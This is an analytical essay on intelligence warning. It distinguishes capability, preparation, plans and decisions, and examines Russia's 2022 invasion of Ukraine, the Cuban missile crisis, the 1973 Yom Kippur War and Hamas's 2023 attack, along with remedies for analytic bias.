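It helps to separate four things. A capability is what an actor could do with the forces it has in place. Preparations create this capability or make it ready to use. A conditional plan is what leaders intend to do in certain circumstances, such as invade unless a neighbour gives way. A decision is the act of choosing a course of action.

Capability, preparation and decision do not always come in the same order. In 1956 the Soviet Union completed its military preparations within days of the Hungarian revolt, but some of its units waited for months before it invaded Czechoslovakia. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1980s review of strategic warning by Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence official. Nicoll concluded that planning, preparation and training may last up to a year after the armed forces are first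 told to prepare, but that the final readying and deployment may be quite short.

Troop movements are good evidence of capability and preparation. They are weaker evidence of a conditional plan to attack, because a bluffing government also moves troops. They are weakest as evidence of a decision, because the troops may be in the same positions the day before the leaders decide and the day after.

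A bluff and a conditional plan may still look alike when the crisis is over. If the neighbour gives way, neither leads to war, and they differ only in what the actor would have done if the neighbour had refused.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the American political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge intentions. It covers American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

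She compared three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's long-term aims. They might rely on its military capabilities, especially on whether these are growing. They might rely on costly signals, which are actions, such as invading a country or withdrawing from one, that are too expensive or risky to take just for show. Her own explanation was that different observers attend to different things. Leaders would notice vivid information that fits their existing beliefs, including their impressions of the people they meet, while intelligence services would rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons. For each explanation, she checked whether opinions changed when it predicted they would, and whether officials gave that kind of evidence as their reason.

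Her own explanation fitted the evidence best. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent President Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet military build-up would have strengthened his case for a tougher policy. Carter changed his mind about Soviet aims after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed him personally. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, considered the invasion an aberration.

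In those years, the American intelligence agencies based their joint estimates mainly on Soviet military strength. They disagreed about Soviet intentions, and those that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive.

Reagan came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over four summit meetings. By mid-1988, after Gorbachev had begun withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and had proposed major domestic reforms, Reagan no longer thought the Soviet Union intended to expand. The intelligence estimates did not reflect the same view until mid-1989.

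British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. The British chiefs of staff calculated how fast Germany was arming. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it went to war in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo studies how states judge long-term aims rather than how they foresee a particular attack, and she does not ask who was right. Her British evidence on intelligence services is also weak, because the Foreign Office, not the chiefs of staff, was responsible for political intelligence. But the American cases show that the agencies did judge intentions, mostly by inferring them from capabilities. She points out that this could become circular, because the agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and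 then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

### Russia's build-up in 2021 and 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a good test of these distinctions because several governments watched the same troops and drew different conclusions. The fullest account is Shaun Walker's February 2026 investigation for the Guardian, which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, many of them unnamed. They spoke after the invasion, and those who had been right had a reason to stress how clear the evidence was.

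In the spring of 2021, Russian troops gathered along Ukraine's borders and in occupied Crimea, officially for exercises. Ukrainian sources put their number as high as 80,000. The United States had intelligence that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. A week before the speech, President Joe Biden called Putin, objected to the build-up and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that the exercises were over. When the two presidents met in Geneva in June, Putin hardly mentioned Ukraine.

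This episode fits several explanations. The offer of a summit may have persuaded Putin to hold off, the troops may only have been there to apply pressure, or he may already have meant to attack later. The last explanation fits Walker's account best, but the CIA never established when Putin decided to attack. Some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020, when he changed the constitution so he could stay in power beyond 2024. They were looking back at events that had seemed unrelated at the time, and they already knew that he had invaded.

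The troops began to gather again in September 2021. According to Abdalla and colleagues, important units that had taken part in a large exercise, Zapad-21, stayed in Belarus afterwards with big stocks of ammunition. Satellite images showed the arrival of the supporting units that an invasion force would need, and American officials were concerned about the distribution of medical supplies. By December, they believed that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops and could have up to 175,000 ready for an offensive early in 2022.

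The secret intelligence was more alarming than the troop numbers. In the spring, American officials had thought Russia might annex the Donbas, the eastern region where its proxies had been fighting since 2014, or at most seize a strip of land linking it to Crimea. In the autumn they saw signs of possible action west of the Dnipro, the river that divides Ukraine, and of a plan to take Kyiv. None of the military communications they intercepted mentioned an invasion, but some involved actions that would have made little sense without one. Two interviewees said intercepts from the Main Operations Directorate, the part of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans, were a likely source.

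In November, Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Putin against an invasion. Burns could speak to Putin only by telephone. Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea. When Burns returned, Biden asked him whether Putin was going to invade, and Burns said yes. The administration's official position was more cautious. In December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin had not yet decided, and this remained the main American view into January.

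By then the United States and Britain had a fairly clear picture of the war plan, and in January they learned more. Russian troops would attack from several directions, including Belarus, and airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. Russia planned to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky, and its officials were compiling lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute.

All this was strong evidence of capability, preparation and a plan, but it did not prove that Putin had decided to carry the plan out. Estonia's foreign intelligence service also distinguished readiness from decision, judging that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and that after this "only a political decision is required".

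### Why Paris, Berlin, Warsaw and Kyiv expected something else

French, German and Ukrainian officials mostly thought the build-up was a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine. The Polish foreign intelligence service expected at most a limited attack in the Donbas. Étienne de Poncins, the French ambassador in Kyiv, told the Guardian that France had the same information about the troops and differed only about what Putin was thinking. A British defence intelligence official thought the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British had started by asking why he wouldn't.

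The doubters' best argument was that the Russian force was too small. A Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight an invasion. Even that would have meant about 4 million people, far more than the assembled troops could control. The Europeans reasoned that Russia could not hold Ukraine and that Putin was too rational to try. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that his services had expected a conquest to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options.

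The Poles had looked closely at the troops in Belarus, who would have to take Kyiv. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of the Polish intelligence service, recalled that they were mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training. To his analysts, the troops looked like a diversion meant to draw Ukrainian forces away from the Donbas. British officials, however, had noted large stocks of ammunition in Belarus, so the allies disagreed about a basic part of Russia's capability.

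The doubters were largely right about what the Russian army could do, but they wrongly assumed that Russia's leaders agreed with them. A force too small to hold Ukraine is evidence against an invasion only if the people who would order it also think the force is too small. Krawczyk's service assumed that Russian intelligence would tell Putin that Ukrainians would resist. But a government that expects nine out of ten people in a country to accept its rule would not think it needs a large army to occupy that country. If any Western service had those Russian estimates before the invasion, they were better evidence of Putin's intentions than the number of troops was. In 1973 and 2023, Israeli analysts also relied too heavily on what an adversary would rationally do.

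Zelensky had another reason to doubt the warnings. He feared that public talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that Putin's real plan was to do this damage without invading. If so, the Americans and British were helping the bluff work. In November 2021 he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake.

Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's chief of staff, reportedly believed that Russia preferred operations it could deny and would not break openly with the West. He often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Kozak had long experience of Putin, but he apparently did not realise that an invasion was coming until 21 February, three days before it began. If he told Yermak that the warnings were absurd, he probably meant it. But his reassurance would have been worthless as evidence, because he would have given it whether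 or not Putin was planning a war.

Abdalla and colleagues report that Ukrainian analysts were also waiting for Russia to order certain tactical preparations that the analysts considered essential to a successful invasion. Those orders did not appear before 24 February, and Russia invaded without them. The analysts' expectation was based on how a competent army would attack, and an adversary does not always attack that way.

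Many Europeans distrusted the warnings because of Iraq. One European foreign minister told Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, that they had believed the Americans in 2003. The Americans and British shared more intelligence than usual, but they often hid where the most sensitive material came from to protect their sources. The minister recalled that the Americans had asked their allies to take their word for it.

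### The orders to commanders

In the third week of February, American intelligence officials said they had information that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed with an invasion. Biden responded that he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war and that he expected an attack within days. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary the British defence research institute published on the day of the attack, records both statements.

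Putin's order was direct evidence of a decision to attack. Before learning of it, US officials had to infer a decision from the troops and the war plan, which would have looked much the same without one. Putin could still have withdrawn the order, as Hitler repeatedly did before attacking in the west.

The claim convinced fewer people in Europe. The officials who had collected the intelligence could judge it as direct evidence, but a minister in Paris or Berlin who could not see its source had only an American statement, which was worth as much as the minister trusted the Americans. In their assessments, the French and Germans eventually accepted that some military action was possible but still ruled out a full-scale attack on Kyiv. Burkhard has suggested that French military intelligence accepted only on the evening before that an attack was imminent, after allies sent it more information.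 Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew into Kyiv that evening for meetings the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus, which it had earlier dismissed as a diversion. In the second week of February, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus told the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky reportedly heard the recording and remained unconvinced. The message was strong evidence that Kyiv was a target, but the commander could have expected to go there without knowing whether Putin had made a final decision.

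Even the orders did not show when Putin decided. Abdalla and colleagues credit American intelligence with correctly judging that he would wait until the last minute, and note that the invasion surprised members of his own government. Their surprise shows that he told very few people, but he could have kept an early decision secret as easily as a late one.

### Evidence that separated an attack from a bluff

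By February the two main alternatives to a full-scale invasion were a bluff and a limited operation in the Donbas. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explains the evidence.

| Evidence | Would a bluff explain it? | Would a limited Donbas operation explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Massed troops at the border | Yes | Yes |
| Units left in Belarus after an exercise | Yes, as a threat to Kyiv | Yes, as a diversion |
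| Supporting units and medical supplies | Only if Russia wanted the bluff to look thorough | Yes |
| Intercepted messages about actions with little purpose short of an invasion | Hardly | Depends on the actions, which officials have not disclosed |
| Secret plans to replace the government in Kyiv | Hardly | Hardly |
| Reassurance from Russian officials who did not know the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to commanders to proceed with an invasion | Hardly, unless Russia planted them | Only if the orders were for a limited attack |

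RUSI noted that the build-up of Russian troops at the border was undeniable, but that whether it was a war of nerves or preparation for an invasion remained open to interpretation. One British official thought analysts had to work quite hard to find any explanation other than that Russia intended to use the troops. But Russia had massed troops in the spring and then ended its exercises, so it was plausible that the build-up was only a threat.

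Russia's secret preparations were better evidence against a bluff. Pressure on another government works only if that government notices it. If Russia only wanted to frighten Kyiv, it had little reason to secretly plan a new political order in Ukraine and draw up lists of people to detain. The Ukrainian security service also found that Russian agents had widened their recruiting in the year before the invasion, from senior officials to chauffeurs and low-level staff.

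These preparations were also evidence against a limited operation, because Russia did not need a new government in Kyiv to seize more of the Donbas. But they were still compatible with a conditional plan that Putin might never carry out. Only the orders bore directly on his decision, and the Americans reported them about a week before the attack. They had first told NATO's intelligence chiefs in mid-November, more than three months before the invasion, that there was a real chance of a massive attack.

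Conversations with Putin did not settle the matter. Burns came back from Moscow in November more worried. President Emmanuel Macron spent six hours with Putin in February and announced that Putin had assured him Russia would not escalate. Both men inferred Putin's intentions from personal contact, as Yarhi-Milo found earlier leaders had done. Burns was right, but he had seen the intelligence before he left, so his success is weak evidence that such impressions are reliable.

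### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

Washington and London correctly judged Russia's intentions but overestimated its military capability. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, said they had expected Russia to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks. They assumed they would then be helping partisans resist an occupation while the Ukrainian government worked from exile or held on in the west of the country.

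This forecast affected the help Ukraine received. When Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's new defence minister, visited the Pentagon in November 2021, he asked for more and better weapons and got a firm refusal. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine.

The intelligence that revealed the plan may have contributed to the mistake. American and British analysts relied too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its forces, and an American official said the Russian system encourages people to make things sound better than they are. A stolen war plan is good evidence of what its planners mean to do, but it also contains their errors. Russian commanders expected to control most of Ukraine within days, so they left its power and telephone networks largely intact for the occupation. Ukrainian forces used those networks to organise their defence.

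Abdalla and colleagues think it would be unfair to call the forecast of a quick defeat an intelligence failure, because British and American support made a significant difference to Ukraine's resistance. This defence is only partial, because officials knew what support they had sent before the invasion, and a British defence intelligence official said that they still assumed the war would be short on the day it began.

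European officials had thought Russia's plan to invade Ukraine was insane, and it did fail. They judged Russia's capability better than the Americans and British did, but its intentions worse. If American analysts had followed the old rule of reporting only capability in February 2022, they would have wrongly reported that Russia could take Kyiv within weeks and left out their correct judgment that it was about to try.

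## Beliefs about what the actor would never do

French and German officials doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine because they thought Putin was too rational to try it. This was a theory of the actor, a set of beliefs about what an adversary wants, what it fears and which risks it will accept. Analysts cannot work without one. A photograph may clearly show an anti-aircraft battery, but analysts can't tell what it is for without some idea of the government that sent it.

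An analyst's theory of the adversary affects both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule. It affects the likelihood ratio because the analyst has to imagine how this adversary would behave with the plan and without it. The theory also affects what analysts look for, which the rule does not cover. One mistaken belief can therefore lower the starting probability, make each new sign look weak, and leave nobody searching for the evidence that would correct it.

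The most dangerous belief about an adversary is that it would never take a certain action. An analyst who gives an action a probability of zero can never raise that probability by Bayes's rule, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hardly any analysts write down zero, but those who are sure enough that an adversary won't take the action can find a harmless explanation for almost any evidence that it will.

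### Cuba, 1962

In July 1962, Soviet ships began bringing large quantities of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion the year before. By 11 September, American intelligence had confirmed 12 sites for surface-to-air missiles and thought there might eventually be 24, enough to defend the whole island. The missiles were SA-2s, the type that had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960.

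John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union was preparing to install nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, written after the missiles were discovered, lists his warnings. On 10 August, before anyone had identified the new equipment, he speculated that it might include medium-range ballistic missiles. On 23 August he asked President Kennedy and his advisers why Cuba needed so many air-defence sites, unless they were there to conceal such missiles. He spent most of September on honeymoon in France and continued to argue his case by cable. On 10 September he wrote that the defences were extremely costly and seemed to exceed what the Soviet Union had given most of its satellite states. He thought they might be meant to stop American overflights before the ballistic missiles arrived.

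The CIA's Board of National Estimates, the senior analysts responsible for the government's joint forecasts, disagreed with McCone. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables, CIA analysts considered his argument and concluded that the Soviet Union would not risk provoking an American military reaction. They also had good reason to consider the SA-2s weak evidence. Max Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, notes that the Soviet Union had already sent the same weapon to other client states without following up with strategic missiles in any of them. McCone's best point was the scale of the defences, since their presence alone proved little.

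In their joint estimate of 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies concluded that the main purpose of the build-up was to protect Castro's government from an American attack. They acknowledged that ballistic missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than Soviet leaders had shown before. McCone objected the next day that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position in every other dispute, so they might take an unexpected risk to get one.

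No American agency had direct evidence of the Soviet decision. Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana, on 17 and 18 September, but no American aircraft photographed it for almost a month. On 10 September, Kennedy's advisers had cut back the U-2 flights because they feared a political crisis if Cuba shot one down. They replaced a long overflight with four missions that stayed offshore or crossed only small parts of the island, and bad weather stretched these out until 7 October. Marshall Carter, who was running the CIA in McCone's absence, objected. The new estimate did not help his case, because it made missiles seem unlikely. Officials also presumed that any ballistic missiles would arrive only after the air defences were complete, which still seemed weeks away. McCone had assumed the same in his cables, so following his theory would also have meant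 looking too late.

By late August, the CIA was leaving raw reports on the build-up in Cuba out of its publications for the whole intelligence community unless photographs confirmed them, and Kennedy made this practice official on 1 September. The raw reports still circulated normally. Those about western Cuba could hardly be confirmed when no aircraft was photographing it. In post-mortem papers published by the National Security Archive, CIA officials say that the publication ban prolonged scepticism about the missiles "until the eleventh hour".

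An agent's report finally directed attention to the mountains near San Cristóbal, where it described very secret work, apparently involving missiles. Two refugees had also seen large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers feared that other officials would dismiss a request from their own agency as politically motivated, so they asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to propose a reconnaissance flight over the area. The president approved it on 9 October, although a CIA officer had estimated a one-in-six chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba. On 14 October, the aircraft took 928 photographs in six minutes, and the next day analysts found medium-range ballistic missiles in them. Nobody had to infer the deployment any longer because the photographs showed it, although they did not record the Soviet decision behind it.

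McCone was right that the SA-2s were a sign of ballistic missiles but wrong about how the two were connected. Holland cites an account of the Soviet plan in which the SA-2s were there only to defend the missiles from air attack. Khrushchev wrongly believed that camouflage would hide the missiles from American aircraft. McCone also started with a higher prior than his colleagues because he thought Khrushchev would want to make up for the Soviet Union's inferiority in nuclear missiles. Many of them discounted his views because he was so suspicious of the Soviet Union and because in August he had suggested staging a provocation as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Someone with those views might have predicted missiles on much thinner evidence, so his success does not prove that he read the air defences better than the board did.

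### Kent's defence

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) defends the estimate, for which he was responsible as chairman of the board. He argues that his analysts weighed the evidence with open minds and had very little evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight items that could relate to offensive weapons, from more than a thousand that human observers had reported over six months. Kent thinks no more than two or three of the eight should have made anyone stop and think, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Photographs had also repeatedly proved the observers wrong.

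Without direct evidence, the board relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had acted cautiously in earlier crises, and the board assumed they knew how much a communist Cuba outraged Americans. Kent writes that this pattern strongly suggested the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba. He says the board missed the decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He also claims some vindication, arguing that Khrushchev had misread the American mood, since the United States reacted as strongly as Kent's analysts had expected and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

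This defence is not convincing. The board's task was to forecast what Khrushchev would do, which depended more on what he believed about the United States than on whether he was right. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, points out that nobody seems to have tested the assumption that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. Smith also says that Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to deter the United States from acting when it learned of them. If so, Khrushchev thought he could avoid the risk that was supposed to stop him.

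The board's estimate concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to deter an American attack on Cuba, but Kent concedes that his analysts did not go on to argue that Soviet leaders might expect long-range missiles to deter it even better. Two years later he was still speculating that Soviet leaders had sent the missiles because they thought American resolve was weakening. Smith, however, says that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was very worried that it would invade Cuba.

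### Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt sent its army across the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, while Syria attacked Israel from the north. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and its defence plans assumed 48 hours' warning to mobilise them.

Israeli intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. They called this theory "the Concept". It began as a reasonable inference from good evidence, including secret Egyptian material in which President Anwar Sadat's government set out this requirement. But in the autumn of 1972, Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons, and Israeli analysts did not revise the Concept.

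*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how the theory determined what Israel watched. Egyptian doctrine followed the Soviet model, in which a war would begin with bombing enemy air bases. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore monitored Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force could not be ready before the winter. The Egyptians thought they would lose too many aircraft in a raid on Israeli airfields, so they planned to start with a ground assault across the canal instead.

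A hypothetical example shows how much this mistake could distort an estimate. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability of war and sees no unusual activity at Egypt's airfields. The analyst would expect to see this 5 per cent of the time if Egypt is about to attack and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 18, so the probability of war falls to 0.6 per cent. If the analyst then sees a strong sign of war, one that is 10 times as likely if Egypt is about to attack as if it is not, the probability rises to only about 6 per cent. But if Egypt does not plan to open with an air attack, quiet airfields are equally likely whether or not war is coming, so they should not change the estimate. The same strong sign would then raise it from 10 to 53 per cent.

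The signs on the canal also had a harmless explanation. Since the late 1960s, Egypt had held yearly exercises there that simulated an attack on Israel, partly to accustom Israeli analysts to seeing troops arrive. About a week before the war, it announced that four divisions of reservists would take part in that year's exercise. On 4 October it announced that 20,000 reservists were going home. A government about to attack could easily make such an announcement, so it should have carried little weight, but it fitted the explanation Israeli analysts already preferred.

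Events the previous spring had made the explanation more persuasive. Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May 1973, and Egyptian forces were making preparations. Zeira thought war was unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway. No attack came, which seemed to prove Zeira right. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat postponed an attack or never intended one that month, and Zeira's theory deserves credit only in the second case.

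On 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could hardly explain. The next day, military intelligence acknowledged in a report that the Egyptian deployment on the canal looked like preparation for an attack, but still called war improbable because its analysts saw no sign that Egypt had changed its view of the balance of forces. They were using the Concept to overrule the indicators that a warning would have to be based on.

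Late on 5 October, Israel received direct evidence. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Sadat and a son-in-law of the previous Egyptian president, was a source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He told its director in London that the war would begin the next day. Israeli leaders had the message before dawn, but they still had to interpret it. No attack had followed Marwan's earlier warnings, and Zeira still had doubts. Marwan also expected the attack around sunset, but it came at about two in the afternoon. Israel called up reservists on the morning of 6 October, two days later than its plans required.

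The Israeli government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission blamed military intelligence for holding on to the Concept and recommended removing Zeira and Elazar from their posts. Copple notes that the commission also wanted intelligence analysis to include more diverse perspectives and dissenting opinions.

### Israel, 2023

Fifty years later, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, surprised Israel even though Israel had the group's plan of attack in writing. On 7 October 2023, Hamas sent thousands of fighters across the border. They killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

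Israeli officers called the written plan "Jericho Wall". In 2016 and 2017, Israel received its first intelligence about a scheme to break through the defences around Gaza. In May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, military intelligence obtained a detailed operational version. The army's Gaza Division soon circulated an analysis with maps and drawings, but no substantial preparations followed. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of the plan only after the attack.

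Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force that Hamas wanted to build, not an operation it was about to carry out. Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, called it "aspirational". The Jerusalem Post reports in *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* that the Gaza Division's intelligence officer is also thought to have firmly rejected the idea that Hamas would carry out the plan.

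They believed that Hamas was deterred. A military team under the retired general Roni Numa has studied how the plan was handled, and Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported its preliminary findings in July 2026 in *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. The team found that this belief had persisted under three chiefs of staff, and that the problem was how officers interpreted the information, not a lack of it. The newspaper Felesteen, which carried a longer version of the report, adds that the senior officers who saw the 2022 document did not know about the earlier ones. They took it for a new idea, when it was the latest stage of a plan that Hamas had been developing for years.

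A belief about Hamas's capability supported the belief about its intentions. In February 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released extracts from the security services' assessments because he wanted to show that the services had misled him. Liberal.gr's *Αιχμές Νετανιάχου κατά Σιν Μπετ και IDF* reproduces several. In 2018 and 2019, military intelligence judged that a full raid above ground was unlikely. In February 2023, the domestic security service, the Shin Bet, said that Hamas still had no effective answer to the border barrier.

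Netanyahu chose these extracts to defend himself. He also cited an assessment of 21 September 2023 in which the Mossad said that Hamas was taking care not to be drawn into a military confrontation. Ynet's *המסמך שפרסם נתניהו עמוס בשקרים וסילופים. ואנחנו חושפים אותם אחד-אחד* found that he had left out the end of the sentence, where the Mossad added that Hamas was not deterred from a confrontation if one were required. The full sentence therefore described a conditional intention rather than deterrence.

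There were signs that Hamas was working on the capability. A review led by another retired general, Sami Turgeman, found that in the year before the attack Hamas had become better able to strike observation systems with rockets and explosive drones, and to breach the barrier. A warrant officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as "V.", warned that Hamas had a clear plan, and reported in July 2023 that one of its exercises closely resembled that plan. Her superiors dismissed the warnings.

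The Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, also examined the night before the attack. Among other signs, dozens of phones in Gaza had been switched to Israeli SIM cards, which would work inside Israel. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. Senior officers discussed the signs in the early hours and thought an exercise or a defensive precaution was more likely than an attack. They did not put the border force on full alert, and the attack began at 6:29 that morning. The earlier activations were a good reason to treat the cards alone as weak evidence. But the officers weighed the cards mainly against the belief that Hamas was deterred, when they could have considered them together with a plan that required large numbers of men to enter Israel.

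The case shows how much interpretation even a genuine plan of attack may need. The document proved that Hamas had worked out how to overrun the Gaza Division, but armies write many plans that they never use. It was direct evidence of a decision only if the plan was in force, which the text could not establish. Ynet reports that Raed Saad, who drew up the plan as head of operations in Hamas's military wing, argued against carrying it out because Israel's response would devastate Gaza and destroy the organisation. His leaders, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post. The Israeli officers who thought an attack would be ruinous for Hamas reasoned much as Saad did, but he did not make the decision.

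### When the theory has usually been right

Kent's best argument is that theories like his usually work. He says that national estimates had forecast governments' behaviour correctly in hundreds of cases, because leaders are normally sane, consult their advisers, understand their national interests and are well informed. When a leader departs sharply from that pattern, analysts without hard evidence will probably misjudge him every time. Kent thinks no method could predict exactly when an enemy is about to make a dramatic mistake.

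Some of his colleagues thought less of the record. Chester Cooper, a senior CIA analyst in 1962, told a conference thirty years later that the national estimates' record in that period "was not very good", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Neither man gave a count that would settle the question.

Suppose an accurate count showed that the Soviet Union had acted cautiously in 95 of 100 comparable situations. An analyst who always predicted caution would be right 95 times, and one who always predicted boldness only five times. The first analyst has the better theory and should not abandon it after one failure. But his record does not show whether he would recognise a bold move, because he has never predicted one.

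Some of the successes may also be false. Israeli investigators found during the war that Hamas had come close to launching its plan at least twice in the two years before October 2023. Neither the Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time, so the quiet looked like further proof that Hamas was deterred, when it had only held back. An analyst who counts every quiet month as a success for the theory will become more confident while the danger grows.

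The board could reasonably call missiles in Cuba unlikely, and Zlotnick's later reconstruction started from the same judgement. The board's more serious fault was failing to examine the assumptions behind that judgement. Holland argues that the wrong estimate mattered less than the missing photographs, because photographs could show whether the missiles were there, whatever analysts believed about Khrushchev.

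### Do the usual remedies work?

One common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view, or a red team, which plays the enemy. Kent thought little of red teams. He describes one in which former communists simulated the Soviet leadership and produced perfect Marxist solutions that, in his view, no actual Soviet leader would have considered. He preferred to trust country specialists. Smith replies that specialists may be the worst at recognising a radical change in their own field, and recommends structured methods that force them to state and test their assumptions. He does not test whether those methods would have produced a better estimate.

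Even a red team that correctly imagines an attack may not change anything. Copple notes that the US Navy's war games against Japan had begun with a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, and that in December 1940 the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii warned that the first attack would probably be an air strike there. The Japanese attack a year later still came as a surprise.

Israel provides the longest practical trial of devil's advocacy. After the 1973 war, its military intelligence service set up a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, and the unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in 2023. That failure shows that having such a unit is not enough, but not that the unit was useless, since it may have corrected other errors that never became public. Assigned dissent may also be less useful than sincere dissent. In an experiment described in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic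 Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups had more original ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when a member only played devil's advocate.

All three cases had a sincere dissenter. McCone dissented as head of the CIA. In early October 1973, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. V. made her case inside Unit 8200. In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave her a certificate of appreciation, and JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) quotes him condemning the "suppression of critical thinking". We remember these dissenters because they were right. After a surprise, investigators can usually find someone who predicted it, but they seldom count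 the people who predicted attacks that never came. A service that wants to benefit from dissent therefore needs a way to check it, such as a reconnaissance flight or a search for earlier versions of a captured plan.

Analysts can also state in advance what evidence would change their minds. This makes it harder to explain away each new sign, but a list of such evidence based on their current theory will repeat the theory's errors. The Concept was a kind of checklist, and Egypt attacked without meeting its conditions. Ukrainian analysts made a similar mistake in 2022 when they waited for preparations that Russia never ordered. A better list would include events that are hard to explain if the theory is true, such as the departure of Soviet families in 1973, even if nobody thinks an attack would require them.

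Somebody also has to reopen the judgement when such a sign appears. Kent's board revised an estimate only if the new evidence was firm and pointed to something significantly different from what the estimate said. Kent defends this rule because the board would otherwise have been rewriting estimates almost daily. But early evidence of a secret deployment is rarely firm, so the rule favoured the existing estimate in the cases where that estimate was most likely to be wrong.

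A separate warning staff, such as the American one where Grabo worked, can at least spend its time on unlikely dangers. Its independence helps less if it relies on the same sources and assumptions as everyone else. By 2023 Israel had several intelligence services, as the Agranat Commission would have wanted, but its military intelligence and the Shin Bet both underestimated Hamas. The United States made its own assessments of Egypt in 1973, and Batchelder recalls that an American post-mortem found them plainly wrong too.

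After October 2023, the Israeli military returned to the old rule of preparing for what enemies can do rather than what they intend. Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* reports that it now plans to prepare this way for surprise attacks on several fronts. The rule would have helped the troops at the Gaza border, who had prepared mainly for disturbances at the fence and had not trained adequately for a large raid, according to Ynet's *IDF probe* on the fall of the Paga outpost.

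Applying the rule to a whole country is expensive, and Zamir says the army will have to grow. Kent had objected to a related practice, writing estimates that assume an adversary will do the worst it can. He thought policymakers would either stop listening to such estimates or be frightened into a bad decision. This objection applies less to planning by capability, because a garrison can train for a raid without anyone predicting one.

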